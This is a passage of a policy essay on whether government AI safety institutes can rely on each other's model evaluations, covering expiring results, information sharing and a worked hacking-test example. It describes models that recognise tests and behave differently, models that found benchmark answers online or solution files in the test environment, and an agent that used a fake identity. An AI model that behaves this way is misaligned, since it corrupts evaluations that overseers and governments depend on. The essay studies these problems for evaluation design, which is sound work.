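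All these arrangements except the EU's device system leave governments considerable room to refuse or reinterpret a finding. The PIP fraud showed how much harm one wrong certificate can do under the EU system. AI institutes are free to refuse any finding, but refusal is most useful to an institute that can then run its own check. If the FDA rejects an inspection report on a plant in Lyon, it can send its own team there, but an AI institute that rejects a report on an unreleased model may not have access to the model to test it.

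### Results that expire

AI test results can go out of date faster than a factory inspection report, because a factory usually changes slowly, while a developer can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon. CEPA reports that the British institute tested GPT-5 before its 2025 release and found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, all of which OpenAI fixed before the release. Anyone who relied on the original findings would have been wrong about the model the public received.

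Different changes undermine different results:

| Change | Results that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | All of them |
| Users give it better tools or more computing per task | Findings that it could not do something |
| The developer alters the safeguards | Findings about what ordinary users can get from it |
| Someone discovers a new jailbreak | Findings that the safeguards held |
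| Another company hosts the model | Any score, since hosts can run the same model with materially different abilities |

A government could rely on an alarming test result for much longer than on a reassuring one. A model that has broken into a test network remains capable of doing so for as long as anyone can run that version, but a failure to break in holds only for the prompts, tools and computing power that the testers tried.

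The British institute, AISI, considers repeat tests essential for tracking abilities and safeguards over time. A recognition agreement would need to require them. A fixed expiry date is simple, but it would leave a report valid after a major update and invalidate it when nothing had changed. It would be better to list the changes that end a report's validity and add an outer limit of some months, in case testing methods improve. Nobody has measured how fast results lose their value, so any limit would be a guess.

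The developer usually learns of a change first, so it would have to tell the institute. The receiving institute could also run a small set of public questions on the released model and compare the scores with those in the report. NAAIMES recommends a similar comparison for spotting a badly hosted model. The comparison would catch large changes but could easily miss a weakened safeguard.

### Models that recognise a test

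Regulators can stop a factory from preparing for an inspection by arriving unannounced. An AI model may still recognize a test that was kept secret, because the test itself often contains clues, such as a company network with no employees or an email that no real person would write.

NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests it is being tested. Testers can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, and they should report any they find. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring this is still an open research problem. A transcript with no such remarks is therefore weak evidence that the model behaved as it would in real use.

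A model might refuse a harmful request because it recognises a test, and so look safer than it is. It might also look more dangerous than it is, by doing something reckless because it takes the setting for a harmless simulation. The agent that applied under a fake identity in the third exercise may have done this.

A second institute may not catch this problem, which makes it harder for governments to rely on each other's tests. If two teams use the same puzzles and software, the model gets the same clues both times, and the scores will agree even if both are misleading. Drug regulators had the same problem with valsartan. Repeating a test can expose careless work, but only a differently designed test is likely to reveal this problem. Testers could also compare results with records of real use, though developers hold those records and users have a right to privacy.

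Here too, success is more informative than failure. A model that solves a hard hacking puzzle without cheating has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But NAAIMES lists models that searched for benchmark answers online or found solution files left in the testing environment, so someone needs to read the transcripts even when a score is alarming.

### Results too sensitive to share

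The United States and the EU took almost two decades to arrange to share full drug inspection reports, and a leaked tablet recipe mainly hurts one company. Leaked AI tests could do more harm, because a set of questions about biological weapons, with answers, could help someone build a weapon.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how risky a leak would be. The two institutes would share testing standards and software with the whole network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and, once a model is released, the results of its pre-release tests. Before release, those results would go to a few trusted allies at most. These limits are a sensible precaution against leaks, but a government preparing for a dangerous model needs the results before release.

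Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. For example, if an institute runs its private test questions on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to see them and train its next model on them.

ISED proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to developers. If testers can't share the questions even with a trusted government, they could describe how they wrote and checked them and include a few invented examples. This would help the government judge the test's design, but not whether the testers ran it properly.

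A better substitute for sharing files from the most sensitive tests would be to let two cleared officials from the receiving institute read the logs at the testing institute. They would take home only their conclusions, and could bring some questions of their own for the testers to run. This is slow and depends on security clearances, so it would suit a few close allies better than a network of ten.

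An agreement would also have to limit what the recipient may do with the information. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, identifies differences in legal mandates as an obstacle to sharing. A developer that voluntarily shows Britain's institute a model may stop if the test logs go to the EU's AI Office, which can penalise it. The American ban on using shared drug inspection reports for criminal prosecution is a precedent. An AI agreement could bar the recipient from using voluntary test results to fine the developer, though a regulator would be reluctant to ignore evidence of a violation.

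### Existing rules and proposals

Under *Article 39* of the EU's AI Act, a certifier from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The certifier must meet the same requirements as a European body or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127* urges the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

Article 39 would do little for government institutes because it is in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, and the models those institutes test fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI. It is also closely modelled on agreements like the Swiss one for devices, so it could leave foreign certifiers just as exposed to a political dispute.

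A less formal route that doesn't need a treaty might work sooner. A developer could include a British test in its own evidence, and the EU's AI Office could decide how much weight to give it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are supposed to, both in the test and in real use. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* offers developers ways to achieve this.

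*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests that Britain's institute and the AI Office "mutually recognise evaluation results". The two would start with a memorandum of understanding and agree who tests which systems, but keep the most sensitive tests separate. The paper doesn't set out what either side should prove before its results are recognised. When it was written, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations, so there were only British results to recognise. The AI Office has since taken part in the network's hacking tests.

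Politicians have moved more cautiously. In November 2026, British and EU leaders said they would launch a digital partnership next year that could cover AI safety (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*). They haven't settled the details, and they stressed "regulatory autonomy" in their joint statement. Britain and Canada plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, which falls short of recognising test results.

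### The case against early recognition

Thurnherr's 2025 paper warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes stop duplicating each other's work while the field is young. The network's first exercise supports this. Singapore initially scored a model at 89.9% in mathematics, while the Americans scored it at 96.4% on the same test. That difference led the teams to discover that Singapore's answer-length limit and software had lowered its score. If the network had already adopted mutual recognition, Singapore's score might have stood.

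Recognition could also spread uninformative test results. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. An agreement can make a test easier to reuse without improving it. Governments may also find a method harder to drop once several of them have based decisions on it.

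On the other side, duplication takes up scarce testers' time, and each dangerous hacking test carries some risk to outsiders, as Britain's institute learned in August. Each argument seems right about a different kind of duplication. A second team that repeats a routine benchmark is mostly checking for mistakes, and repeating only a sample would be enough for that, but a team that designs its own test of a dangerous ability may discover something the first team never looked for. Governments should therefore give up the routine repeats first. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues make the related suggestion that institutes should interpret results separately when the methods are uncertain.

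### A hacking report from institute A

Suppose institute A has tested an unreleased model and sends its report to institute B, which has no access to the model. The model solved 30 of 100 private hacking puzzles. It also failed all ten attempts at a longer task, breaking into a simulated company network without human help. A concludes that the model would add little to the threat from hackers. B's government has to decide whether to tell hospitals to install their security updates earlier than planned.

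B starts with institute A itself, using the seven criteria from the 2017 US–EU agreement:

| Criterion, adapted to AI | What B learns about A | B's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to test | None, but a contract covers this model and lets A share the logs with B | Enough for this report, not for a lasting arrangement |
| Conflicts of interest | One tester owns shares in the developer, and A kept that person off the team | Met |
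| Ability to evaluate and reduce risks | A described the attack it feared in advance and cut the agents off from the internet | Met |
| Oversight of developers in its territory | A has tested models from three of its country's five leading developers | Partly met, but matters little for one report |
| Sufficient resources, and use of them | A made only ten attempts at the long task | Not met for that task |
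| Testers who can identify danger | In an earlier observed test, B secretly broke five puzzles, and A's team found four | Met for puzzles |
| Tools to protect the public | A can advise the developer but cannot stop a release | Not met |

B can still use A's facts despite the failure on the last criterion, but it can't count on A to make the developer fix a problem. The FDA, by contrast, can expect the French agency to deal with a bad French factory.

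The criteria were written for factories, so B also has to check whether the report is still valid and whether the model recognised the test. The developer has changed the safeguards since A's test, but A ran it with the safeguards off, so the result still applies. But the transcripts show that in two of the ten attempts at the long task, the model wrote that the network looked like an exercise and stopped early, so B can use only eight of the ten failures.

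Eight failures are not very reassuring, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail eight times in a row with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. A would need 29 usable failures to bring that probability below 5%. Real attackers can keep trying, so a success rate of one in ten would be enough for them.

B therefore accepts that the model solved 30 puzzles, but not that the model would add little to the threat. It asks A for more attempts, with more computing power and a more realistic network. If the results won't arrive before the release, B's government should probably tell the hospitals to update early, since an unnecessary update does far less harm than losing a hospital's computers.

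### What could start now

Institutes could already exchange complete logs for models that are on the market, where developers have fewer secrets to protect. They could observe each other's tests on open models, including a few deliberately broken puzzles to see whether the testing team notices. They could also repeat the tests behind a random sample of each other's published results. Small groups can do all of this without a treaty and without waiting for the whole network. South Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data, according to the *Five-step roadmap*.

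These exercises should produce figures the network doesn't yet have. Like the regulators in the MDSAP pilot, AI institutes could count how many of each other's reports they can base decisions on. They could also publish how often repeat runs agree and how many broken puzzles each team misses.

Before governments accept each other's reassuring results about dangerous abilities, they need an agreed method for testing agents, some way to tell whether a model detected that it was being tested, and access to models that continues even if a company or government changes its mind. Setting a deadline would not help without a method, as the 1998 agreement showed. Governments should also wait to share pre-release results with the whole network until its members have shown that they can keep them secret.

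If the repeat runs go well, the first recognition could be as narrow as the FDA's recognition of Slovakia. One institute might accept another's scores on one set of puzzles, for a named version of a model, and keep running its own tests for everything else.
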